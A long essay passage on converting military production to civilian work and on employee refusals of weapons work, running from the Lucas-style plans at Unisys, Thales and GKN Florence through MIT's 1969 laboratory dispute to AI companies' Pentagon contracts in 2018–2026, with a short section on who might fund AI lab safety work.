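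Under his proposal, a compulsory committee could have a plan ready in time, but it couldn't guarantee that anyone would buy the product. To address this, the Minnesota task force recommended that the state make committees compulsory at major military contractors and also favour the resulting products in its own purchasing. Italian metalworkers' unions instead signed contracts in 1988 and 1989 at the aircraft maker Aermacchi and the optics firm Galileo that committed management to raising the civilian share of production. The companies could keep that commitment only if they found civilian customers.

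Congress never made Melman's committees compulsory. It did provide $200 million for conversion in 1990 and $1 billion in 1992, but the Department of Defense, the arms firms' main customer, was in charge of using the money to help them find other customers. The Economic Policy Institute (1992) complained that the department was reluctant and slow to spend it.

### Unisys: the product without the workers

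Unisys, a computer company with a weapons plant in St Paul, Minnesota, laid off about 5,000 people in the state after the merger that created it in 1986. In January 1989 the local branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers started to write an alternative-use plan. It held meetings on the shop floor and adapted a questionnaire from the Lucas stewards. Unlike the stewards, it then hired consultants to work out which of the workers' suggestions were feasible, using two state grants and a small one from the city.

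The final list included traffic-control systems, water-saving irrigation equipment, and low-power ballasts, which regulate the current in fluorescent lights. Minnesota's governor came to the plant gates to support it. One local manager had already dismissed conversion by saying, "We're not going to make shopping carts here", although no such product was on the list. The company would not cooperate with the committee and agreed only to some meetings with a limited agenda.

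In November 1990, five months after the consultants reported, Unisys announced that it would build and operate a satellite-based remote sensing system, one of the products the consultants had suggested. The company planned to put the new facility in Salt Lake City, about 1,600 kilometres from the people who had worked on the plan.

Maki and colleagues take the announcement as evidence that employees' committees can identify products that managers find feasible, which seems right. The announcement is weaker evidence that the committee influenced the company, because a firm rarely decides on a satellite system within five months, and Unisys may have been considering one already. The company was also in poor financial shape to carry out the rest of the plan. Its shares had fallen from $45 in 1987 to $2.25, and Maki and colleagues doubted that it could have financed the whole plan even with willing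 managers.

### Public customers in Augsburg and Barrow

West German employees had more success getting management to take part. In the 1980s, peace campaigners in the metalworkers' union IG Metall formed working groups on arms conversion (Schwarzbach, 2025, *Den Betrieb entrüsten*). By the end of the decade, about 20 committees started by workers were looking for alternative products.

An employee conversion initiative at the Augsburg plant of Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, an aerospace and arms company, helped bring about a partnership between the company and the city in 1988. The partners began with ways for Augsburg's textile industry to save energy and pollute less water, and planned to move on to urban transport. Management had accepted the employees' general idea, and the city supplied a local problem to solve. But the company agreed only to explore uses for its knowledge, not to set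 up a new production line.

According to Schofield (2007), the Barrow Alternative Employment Committee proposed in *Oceans of Work* in 1987 that skilled workers at the shipyard in Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, move from submarines to marine civil engineering. The most important public customer wanted submarines, and the yard kept building them. Lord Case, a former head of the civil service, has described Barrow to a House of Commons committee as the home of British nuclear submarine manufacturing.

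The yard is now building four submarines that will carry nuclear missiles and is due to build up to 12 more with conventional weapons. An Observer article of August 2025, reposted in Salisbury CND's *Barrow, Death = New Life ( Sub )*, says these contracts guarantee jobs for 60 years. Hardly any civilian customer could offer that. A committee may have excellent ideas for other marine work, but it is asking shipbuilders to give up government contracts for a market that somebody still has to develop.

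### Thales: a good market loses to a better one

Medical imaging at Thales, the French arms and electronics group, had a much stronger commercial case. Thales's subsidiary Trixell has a factory at Moirans, near Grenoble, that makes flat detectors that turn X-rays into digital images. In 2012 Thales decided to leave medical work. Employees went on strike and demonstrated, and the factory stayed open.

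The CGT, one of France's main union federations, then proposed that France make complete imaging machines, from the electronic components to the software, rather than just the detectors. According to CGT Thales' *La création d'une filière française de l'imagerie médicale* (2022), a press pack meant to win support for the project, nearly half of the world's X-ray examinations use Thales detectors, and French public spending on medical imaging is about €6 billion a year. Doctors, researchers and hospital directors were consulted on the plan. The product therefore had likely users, and the factory already made its most difficult part, the detector.

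The union says the plan nearly gave Thales a sixth strategic division, but the idea was dropped after the group changed its chief executive and the military market became even more profitable. Only the union's version is available here, but it is plausible, and it suggests that the lack of a customer is too simple an explanation. Thales could have sold medical equipment but expected to earn more from something else.

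Trixell's ownership may have been a further obstacle. Thales owns 51% of the company, and the medical divisions of Philips and Siemens own 24.5% each (Thales, 2025). Philips, Siemens and General Electric dominate the market for complete machines. A French machine would have competed with those made by Trixell's co-owners, which presumably also buy its detectors.

After Thales dropped the plan, the union took it to the government. In April 2021, nine years after the strike, medical imaging became part of the health industry's "sector contract", in which the state and companies make commitments to each other. Franck Perrin of the CGT became co-chair of a working group tasked with creating a centre for prototyping and certifying machines. In 2025 Thales announced another detector project, for surgery guided by live images, and said it would make the detectors in France. The strike had kept the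 medical business going and the plan got the employees a hearing from the government, but Thales has continued to make components rather than whole machines.

### GKN Florence: employees without an employer

At the former GKN factory in Campi Bisenzio, near Florence, the workers eventually tried to run the business themselves. The factory made car parts rather than weapons. Its owner, controlled by the British investment company Melrose Industries, suddenly stopped production on 9 July 2021. The 422 employees responded by forming a permanent assembly at the plant to prevent its dismantling, according to a submission to the Camera dei deputati (2023), the lower house of Italy's parliament. By the time of the submission, 280 employees remained.

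The workers wrote their first plan, for electric buses, with researchers at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa. RIPESS Europe, a network that promotes the solidarity economy, blames the plan's failure on opposition from the authorities. The workers then set up a co-operative called GFF (GKN For Future) and planned to make and recycle solar panels at the factory, with cargo bikes as a sideline.

To do that, they needed the building. In July 2025, the Tuscany region and several local authorities founded a public consortium that could help redevelop the site. Notes from Below's *Ex GKN Florence* reports that six months later the consortium had still not started work, because the authorities had failed to appoint an auditor. Meanwhile, the workers were using up their unemployment benefits.

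In July 2026 they decided to go ahead elsewhere. L'Indipendente's *Ex GKN* (2026) sets out the reduced plan. Some 2,000 supporters had put in about €1.15 million. The co-operative would start making bikes in a rented shed in September and add an industrial line for solar panels later. It expected to employ 24 people in the first year and 47 by the fifth, roughly one in nine of the original workforce. It forecast €3.7 million of investment, about half of it borrowed, and first-year revenue of €2.9 million. That is about €120,000 per worker, which is ambitious for a new manufacturer.

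In late September the consortium adopted a planning scheme for the old site that keeps about 40,000 square metres for industry, according to Met's *Ex GKN, adottato il Piano Regolatore Consortile*. Leonardo Marras, the region's economy minister, credited the former GKN workers for the scheme. At least 5,000 square metres are for established industrial projects, start-ups and workers' co-operatives, which must apply through a public call. By mid-October the workers had ended their occupation after more than five years, and a padlocked chain was on the gates, according to Zazoom's *Gkn finita l’occupazione Una catena al cancello Blindato il concordato* (2026).

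The consortium had also invited manufacturers to express interest in the site by 5 October. None did, according to Alessandro Tomasi, the leader of the regional opposition, who blames the consortium's planning conditions for driving investors away (Nove da Firenze, *Contro la crisi industriale 400 milioni e i dubbi sull'ex GKN*). A court was due to rule on 25 November on a settlement between the factory's owner, which is in liquidation, and its creditors.

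*Relazioni industriali o transizione giusta?* (Pellizzoni and Bastos Sergio Do Nascimento, 2026) traces the workers' difficulties to a legal and cultural view of the firm as private property and to the traditional roles of unions and employers. This explains well why the workers, despite having a plan and public support, spent five years outside negotiations over the building. It explains the empty list of applicants less well, if Tomasi is right that the list is empty. The co-operative raised its own capital and freed itself from a hostile owner, which the Lucas stewards never managed, but it still has to find enough buyers for its cargo bikes.

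### When managers or governments lead

If employees' plans failed mainly because employees wrote them, conversions led by managers should have gone much better, and some did. The American cases below come from Maki and colleagues.

| Company | Customers and how it reached them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frisby Airborne Hydraulics | Civilian aircraft firms, through an entirely new sales staff | Military share of revenue fell from 95% in 1980 to 20% in 1990 |
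| Kaman | Musicians, then industrial buyers of bearings, partly by acquiring small bearing firms | A leading bearing distributor by 1979, but most new work bypassed the aerospace staff |
| Raytheon | Households, through the appliance maker Amana, which it bought in 1965 | Strong appliance sales, but very few of 8,000 laid-off military workers retrained for them |
| Boeing Vertol | Transit authorities in Boston and San Francisco, with $68 million of early orders | Unreliable rail cars; Boeing had left the market by 1980 |

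Frisby comes closest to conversion in Wulf's sense. Its roughly 100 employees went on making much the same hydraulic parts for different aircraft. The two brothers who ran it chose to make the change, though the collapse of a large military customer hastened it. They also eliminated several middle-management positions and asked machine operators how to make the transition. Raytheon's first civilian ventures failed because it didn't know how to market them. It then bought a company that did, and used it to sell a microwave oven developed from military work.

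Boeing's experience with rail cars suggests that orders are not enough. It had public customers and experienced engineers, but it delivered the first cars to Boston before it had finished testing them, to avoid late penalties. Boston eventually refused to accept the last 40. The rail cars employed at most 550 people at a plant where 13,000 had worked during the Vietnam War.

Governments had mixed results too. Soviet planners could order a factory to convert, but they often picked products that didn't suit its skills and equipment, and they gave its managers no time to prepare. China made military factories responsible for their own profits and losses. Civilian goods rose from about 10% of those factories' output in 1978 to 70% in 1990, although some plants never found anything they could sell.

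More recently, some European factories have moved from civilian to military work. In February 2025 the tank maker KNDS agreed to take over a train factory in Görlitz, in eastern Germany, from the French company Alstom to make parts for armoured vehicles, and planned to keep roughly half of the staff. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, made plans to switch car-parts plants in Berlin and Neuss to mainly military work. Neither company needed employees to propose this, because European governments were placing large orders for weapons. The workers at GKN had this trend in mind when they called their fundraising campaign "An action against rearmament".

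These are a handful of cases, and people who write about conversion tend to pick memorable ones. Still, whether the firm had a buyer and knew how to serve one seems to have mattered more than who wrote the plan. The buyer also had to be more attractive than the firm's existing customers, as the employees at Thales discovered. Who wrote the plan made more difference to who benefited. Kaman and Raytheon found new markets without taking most of their military workers with them, and Unisys chose a city where none of the employees who wrote the plan worked. Employees who want to keep their jobs have a reason to write the plan themselves, even if managers could think of the same products.

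### Who would pay for safety work?

Most of the people whom an AI lab's safety work protects will never pay the lab, although its safety staff do not have to find buyers for a new product such as heat pumps.

Business clients are the nearest thing to ordinary customers. A bank that lets an AI system handle payments will pay more for one that follows instructions and keeps data private, so staff who want better monitoring can argue that it would help sales. But the bank mostly cares about its own losses, and has little reason to pay extra for the same model to refuse to help a stranger build a weapon.

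An insurer could put a price on some of the harm to outsiders. If courts hold labs liable for that harm, an insurer can charge less to a lab that tests its models well, and the lab's safety team can count the saving as money it has earned. But insurers usually base such discounts on past losses, and there are hardly any records for the worst accidents people fear from AI. One such accident could also cost more than the insurer and the lab together could pay.

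Regulators can create demand by requiring the work. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Such a rule also binds competitors, so doing the work puts a lab at less of a disadvantage. But labs may do only what the rule specifies. Some weapons firms similarly built to the Pentagon's specifications and took no risks on designs of their own.

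A government could also buy safety research directly. Paying a supplier's costs plus a margin might be sensible in this case, despite what it did to arms firms, because nobody knows in advance what a research project will find and there is no competitive price for the result.

That leaves the lab as its own customer. OpenAI took on this role in August 2026, when it accepted roughly 20% more compute use to monitor its models. Such a budget lasts only as long as management supports it, and medical imaging at Thales shows how quickly a new chief executive and a better market can change management's priorities. The union there now wants a fixed share of profit. CGT Thales' *Lettre ouverte* (2026) asks the group to spend at least 1% of its adjusted net profit on equipment for fighting fires and protecting forests, and to supply it to public services at cost.

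Lab staff could ask for a fixed share of compute in the same way. Researchers would then no longer have to show that each project will bring in revenue, though this would not make safety research profitable. A government and the lab itself are the only likely buyers for work that may take years to be useful and that no client has asked for.

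## Scientists who refused military work, and what their refusals changed

Even a small group of engineers can refuse to work on a weapon, because refusing doesn't require them to find a buyer for something else. Whether their refusal matters depends mostly on how easily the employer can get the work done without them.

Refusal can delay a project by denying it a scarce skill. Suppose a missile guidance system needs ten specialists and the country has twelve. Three refusals would stop the work until somebody trains a replacement. If the country has 200 specialists, three refusals would delay the project by a few weeks while it recruits others.

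Refusal can also weaken political support for a project. When people who understand a weapon publicly decline to build it, voters and legislators may begin to doubt it, even if the employer could replace them all. Some Google employees hoped for both effects in 2018, when they opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

Neither effect is reliable. Other people may take the work, or the institution may move it to a place where nobody objects. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that somebody would always build a major weapon once it was clearly possible. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, quotes his opinion that the hydrogen bomb would have arrived by 1960 even if Edward Teller, its chief advocate, had never been born. If Wigner was right, refusal can only delay such a weapon, though a delay may still be useful because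 a war can end or governments can sign a treaty in the meantime.

### East Kilbride: the only factory that could do the job

The best example of scarcity is the Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, Scotland. In September 1973 the Chilean armed forces used British-made Hawker Hunter jets to overthrow the elected government. A few days later Robert Somerville, a shop steward at the plant, asked a union meeting to condemn the new junta, and it did. Unions in many countries were passing similar motions, but according to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018), East Kilbride was by then the only plant in the world that serviced the Hunter's engines.

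When Chilean engines arrived in 1974, the workers refused to repair them. The engines stayed at the factory until 1978, when they disappeared overnight (The Herald, 2018).

The damage to the Chilean air force is harder to establish. Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015) puts it at half of the force, and Jacobin at most of it. Both estimates may be too high, because both publications admire the boycott and an air force can usually keep some aircraft flying with spare engines and parts from grounded planes. According to the STUC, the federation of Scottish unions, the workers never knew what effect they had had. The Chilean government gave three of them its highest honour for foreigners in 2015, which shows its gratitude but is weaker evidence of military damage.

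Even on a cautious reading, the refusal did what the workers intended, because nobody at the plant repaired those engines for four years. It did not bring down the junta, which ruled until 1990, or change what Rolls-Royce made.

### The atomic scientists in 1945 and 1957

Few of the physicists who built the atomic bomb had this kind of leverage by the time they objected to its use, and hardly any tried to withhold their work. In June 1945 a committee led by James Franck at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory called for a demonstration of the bomb before any attack on Japan. Four senior colleagues, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government against a demonstration. According to the Nuclear Museum, they wrote, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

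Leo Szilard, a physicist at the same laboratory, then tried a petition. In an early draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Harry Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people signed it, and he rewrote it to win wider support. In the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers accepted that the United States might use the bomb if Japan rejected surrender terms that the Allies had published in detail. The concession gained him only about ten more signatures.

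*False Dissenters* (American Diplomacy, 2001) blames Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, for the myth that the Franck Report and Szilard's petition opposed any atomic attack on Japan. Both appealed to the government about how to use the weapon, and the signatories did not threaten to stop work. Such a threat would have come too late by the time of the petition's final version, which is dated the day after the first test bomb exploded in New Mexico.

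The scientists could have stopped earlier, when Germany's defeat removed the reason many of them had joined. Victor Weisskopf, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, later wrote with regret that "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind". Bridger names Joseph Rotblat as the only one who objected to continuing the work.

The dissenters therefore had no visible effect on the project or on the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They had more success with policy after the war, when they lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy and Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission. But they achieved this by founding organisations and persuading politicians, so it is weak evidence of what refusal can achieve.

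Twelve years later, 18 West German physicists did refuse. Konrad Adenauer's government wanted tactical nuclear weapons for its new army, and several physicists had tried privately to talk the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, out of the plan. After Adenauer publicly played down the danger of such weapons in April 1957, the 18 published the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957), mostly written by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, according to the University of Göttingen. They explained that one tactical bomb could do about as much damage as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. They also announced that none of them would help to produce, test or use atomic weapons, though they would go on working on peaceful atomic energy.

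The signatories included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, all Nobel laureates, so Adenauer could hardly dismiss them as ignorant of the subject. But West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. The official plan relied on American warheads, so the physicists were refusing work that it did not require. They had also promised to keep working on reactors, which the government did want.

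The signatories mainly affected public debate, but parliament still voted in March 1958 to equip the army with nuclear-capable weapons, with the Americans keeping the warheads. West Germany never acquired its own bomb, but its dependence on its allies explains that at least as well as the declaration does. In a dissertation on the 18 signatories, Lorenz stresses how much their motives differed and treats the declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physics. That would help to explain the promise about peaceful energy, since physicists who wanted public support for reactors had good reason to distance themselves from bombs.

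### MIT stops work for a day

None of these refusals included a proposal for what the institution should do instead. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to develop one in 1969, when protesters, professors and eventually its president agreed that its weapons laboratories should move toward civilian work.

The engineer Charles Stark Draper founded the Instrumentation Laboratory, one of MIT's two "special laboratories", in the 1930s. It specialised in inertial guidance, in which a computer calculates a vehicle's position from onboard measurements of its turning and acceleration, without any outside signal. The laboratory's systems guided Apollo astronauts to the Moon. They also guided the American submarine-launched nuclear missiles Polaris and Poseidon, and a single Poseidon could send warheads to several targets.

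At its peak the laboratory had more than 2,000 employees, half of them on NASA contracts, according to its own history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998). The Pentagon provided about $27 million a year, half of the laboratory's budget (The Harvard Crimson, *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969). Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on radar and missile defence, got 98% of its money from the Pentagon. Together the two laboratories accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in a year (Time, *Universities*), so any change to them would greatly affect MIT.

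Most of the people who started the protest worked elsewhere in the university. Fifty senior professors, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, signed a statement in December 1968 warning that the misuse of science threatened mankind's existence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) reproduces the statement. Students formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee, and faculty members formed the Union of Concerned Scientists.

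The two groups planned to stop research on 4 March 1969. Some thought the word "strike" too confrontational, so they settled on a one-day "research stoppage", according to Inside Higher Ed. The professors also persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection on science and society. In a review of a book about the event, Bunk suggests that the endorsement removed most of the strike's force, since anyone who skipped the laboratory to hear the talks was attending an official university event.

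A longer stoppage by the same people would probably not have hurt Poseidon either, because the Navy depended on the engineers at the Instrumentation Laboratory, and many of them wanted to continue. Bridger found a petition supporting Poseidon that 236 laboratory employees had signed. A union local representing 860 laboratory staff threatened to seek an injunction if MIT cut back research, and its leader said that the economic security of thousands of people was at stake. The union feared that a change of direction would destroy jobs, whereas the stewards at Lucas had seen new products as a way to save them.

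### The Pounds panel's advice

In April the student committee demanded a halt to all weapons research. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused and asked William Pounds, the dean of the business school, to lead a panel of 22 on the future of the laboratories. The panel included students, professors and laboratory staff, among them the linguist Noam Chomsky and two Instrumentation Laboratory engineers. While it met, MIT accepted no new classified projects.

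Laboratory staff gave the panel conflicting testimony about how replaceable they were. Some said that if MIT dropped Poseidon at once, Raytheon and General Electric would continue the work on multiple warheads, only at a higher cost. But one administrator, whose testimony Bridger summarises, estimated that companies working alone would have needed about 20 more years to get as far with inertial guidance.

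Both could be true if very few people could invent such a system, but many more could finish it once the inventors had built a working prototype and shared the design with contractors. In that case, the laboratory's engineers would have had far more power over Poseidon at the start of the project than in 1969, when the Navy was already testing the missile.

The panel reported in May and again in October 1969. According to MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002), a later faculty committee's history of the university's research policies, the panel recommended that MIT should:

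- look for new projects that would give the laboratories a more balanced research programme;
- connect the laboratories more closely with teaching on campus;
- reduce secrecy and the need for security clearances;
- set up a standing committee to review the laboratories' work.

The panel also said the laboratories should refuse to develop prototype weapons except in a "grave national emergency". Its members all agreed that Poseidon was now improper for a university, but they disagreed about a vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most thought it might carry passengers between cities, while Chomsky argued that its main use would be to suppress rebellions in countries under American influence.

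Johnson and the university's governing body went further than Lucas's managers did. The body's executive committee ruled that MIT should accept no new work on weapons intended for deployment, though it could still do basic research with defence applications. Johnson announced that the Polaris and Poseidon guidance contract would not be renewed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969). He also replaced Draper as director with Charles Miller, a civil engineer who had applied computers to urban problems. MIT described this as a retirement, but Draper told the *New York Times*, "I was fired." In October the faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the new policy.

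Unlike the management the Lucas stewards faced, MIT's therefore wanted to convert. But the panel's recommendations were much less detailed than the Lucas Plan. They set a direction without specifying products, staffing or costs. Most of the recorded opposition came from the staff who would have had to carry out the recommendations. Draper said he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?"

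### Looking for civilian money

Draper also predicted that civilian projects would not bring in enough money and that some researchers would leave. His laboratory would have needed another $27 million a year to replace all its Pentagon funding. Administrators agreed that the money would have to come from Washington, but Time noted that the Nixon administration was cutting budgets. Apollo was also winding down, which put the laboratory's existing civilian income at risk just as MIT was asking for more of it. NASA gave the laboratory new work on computerised flight controls and later on the Space Shuttle, but the laboratory did this alongside its missile work.

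Johnson warned in October 1969 that MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories if the money did not appear. That would also be expensive, since Paul Cusick, MIT's comptroller, had told the panel that losing the laboratories could leave the university with an extra $12 million in overheads.

MIT tried the new policy for one academic year. A committee under the chemist John Sheehan, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", reviewed each research proposal. Its doubts delayed the Instrumentation Laboratory's proposal to design the guidance system for Trident, the Navy's next submarine missile. In November protesters tried to block the entrances to the laboratory, but police cleared the streets and it reopened by 9.45 that morning.

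In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would keep Lincoln and give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then the Draper Laboratory. He said that only Lincoln could comply with the ban on deployable weapons. Albert Hill, MIT's vice-president for research, said Lincoln's research was "not so close to the hardware", according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. But Lincoln had also done military work, including developing a radar for finding people under jungle cover in Vietnam.

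Johnson based his decision on the weapons rule, but the lack of civilian funding probably mattered as much. If a civilian sponsor had covered half its budget, Draper's laboratory could have given up missiles and stayed at MIT. It had no such sponsor, so it would have had to shrink drastically to comply with the rule.

### Draper keeps the missiles

Many of the student activists had opposed separation. They wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and change its work, because a laboratory that left the university would be free to go on making weapons.

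They were right to worry. Hill led the team that planned the separation. The team considered selling the laboratory to its employees, using their retirement fund as capital, or to a large defence contractor, but decided to make it an independent non-profit company. In 1971, while the laboratory was still a division of MIT, the Navy gave it overall responsibility for designing Trident's guidance system. MIT's governing body had forbidden new work of this kind less than two years earlier.

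The laboratory became independent on 1 July 1973 and kept all its government contracts. The Pentagon's head of research, John Foster, had helped arrange the transfer and later joined its board. Morgan and colleagues list easier decision-making as one benefit of leaving MIT. The Navy deployed the first Trident missiles in 1979, and in 1983 the laboratory began full-scale development of guidance for their successor. In Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), the laboratory's chief executive still describes national security as its mission.

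The campaign may have delayed Trident's guidance system slightly, but it did not stop any of the missile projects. Its effect on MIT's policies was stronger and lasted longer. Since 1975 the university has required special approval for secret research on campus, and as of 2002 it had never granted that approval. That year a faculty committee recommended banning such research on campus altogether, but it also advised MIT to strengthen its relationship with Draper and use the company's buildings for professors who needed access to classified material.

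The largest change was to MIT itself, which lost one of its biggest laboratories. The protesters don't deserve all the credit, because MIT had already discussed loosening or cutting its ties with the two laboratories in 1956 and 1963, though it made no change either time. In 1969 Johnson appointed the panel within weeks of the stoppage and on the same day he met the student committee, so the protests very likely explain why MIT acted when it did.

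Historians have been cautious about what the wider movement achieved. Bridger calls its effects on university contracts ambiguous. She argues that the failure to convert weapons laboratories, and their removal from elite campuses, helped defence research grow at less prestigious universities and private companies in the suburbs. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, quotes a reporter who thought the 4 March events at Stanford were "not much of a setback for the military-industrial complex" but saw in them the beginning of a wider public interest in science policy. Bridger also thinks these disputes made scientists more independent of the government when they argued about missile defence in the 1980s.

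### The Star Wars pledge

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles. Two years later the Pentagon began recruiting university scientists for it and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Officials angered many physicists by describing the response as overwhelmingly positive.

Opponents at Cornell and the University of Illinois started petitions, and thousands of academics across the country eventually signed a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, they argued that the government wanted prestigious universities involved to win support in Congress, so a researcher who took the money would lend the programme a university's good name. The signatories mainly hoped to deny SDI that legitimacy. They could not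 have left it short of skilled people, given the number of inquiries and the other laboratories and companies that could do the work.

For this strategy to work, politicians had to believe that the signatories spoke for their profession. But by the spring of 1986, about 90 scientists had joined a group that supported SDI. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore paid for a survey of 549 physicists, chosen at random from the American Physical Society's membership list. The physicists opposed SDI by nearly two to one, according to Physics Today (1986). The union was not neutral, but a random sample is much better evidence of what physicists thought than either side's list of signatures.

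The campaign had less effect on the universities. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but gave up the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, told *Physics Today* that the opponents had probably realised a ban would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. Jack Ruina, who had overseen MIT's special laboratories during the 1969 protests, had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged great caution about restricting university research or pressuring colleagues.

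An MIT committee set up in 1986 found that SDI funded only a small part of the research on campus but a major part of the work at Lincoln Laboratory, MIT News reported. Professors at MIT could refuse the money without much affecting the university's largest source of SDI work.

Congress kept funding the programme but gave Reagan less than he asked for. Many physicists also told Congress that the system would not work, and others objected to its cost or its effect on arms control. The pledge probably made those criticisms more credible, but it is hard to say how much of the reduction it explains.

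## Refusing military contracts at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google employees got their company to give up a military contract, which the physicists who boycotted Star Wars had not achieved at their own institutions. Management also publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. By the spring of 2026 Google had dropped the promise and signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

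Google supplied AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. The Software Ethics Casebook excerpts a letter in which employees told Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

Nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's Pentagon contract, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). About a dozen resigned, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed a separate letter supporting the employees.

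Google met with employees and, two weeks after news of the resignations, announced that it would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* attributes the decision to the backlash, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. The employees had asked for immediate cancellation, so even in this case they got less than they wanted. The Pentagon also kept its programme, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work.

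Days later, Pichai published a set of AI principles. In them, Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

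Google called the principles "concrete standards" but also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out at the time that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to these commitments.

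### Google drops the pledge

The pledge lasted until February 2025, when Google removed its whole list of things it would not do, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI lab Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also cited global competition for AI leadership, and thought that democracies should lead and companies should help support national security.

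Google kept two of the four commitments in some form, to weigh benefits against risks and to respect international law and human rights. It dropped the specific bans on weapons and surveillance, which staff could most easily have cited against a particular contract.

The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the protest made Google wary of any project that would help the American defence industry. But management also made another protest harder to organise. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

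The old wording may not have stopped what came next. Google had promised not to build technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and a general-purpose model has no such purpose. Even without the pledge, Google turned down at least one purpose-built military system. A year after dropping the ban, it pulled out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest following an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Next Web. But by then the Pentagon also wanted access to the same models everyone else was using.

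### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a revised contract for the company's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". These positions are further apart than they sound, because much of what Anthropic feared may be legal. Legal experts told Nolan that the American government can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

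The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In late February, employees of the two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing what Anthropic had refused. They thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this could work only while staff at each company did not know the other's position.

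On the evening of 26 February the letter had just over 200 signatures, about 160 of them from Google, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). By 10 March it had nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts the total at almost a thousand. The organisers verified signatures but allowed people to sign anonymously. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 Google AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits.

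The signatories had correctly identified a coordination problem. A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival and prevents nothing, but if every company refuses, the Pentagon has to negotiate. The employees, however, could tell one another only their own positions, not what their executives would do. Sam Altman had said publicly that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would not allow its models in autonomous weapons. He was already negotiating his own deal at the time, according to an Atlantic report summarised in Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*. He announced the deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

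After Anthropic refused, the administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation previously used only for foreign companies. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting their competitor. A court in California found one version of the label unconstitutional in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld another in September.

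Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

### Google signs on the day of the protest

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to reject all classified military work. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their main argument was that harmful uses on classified networks could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

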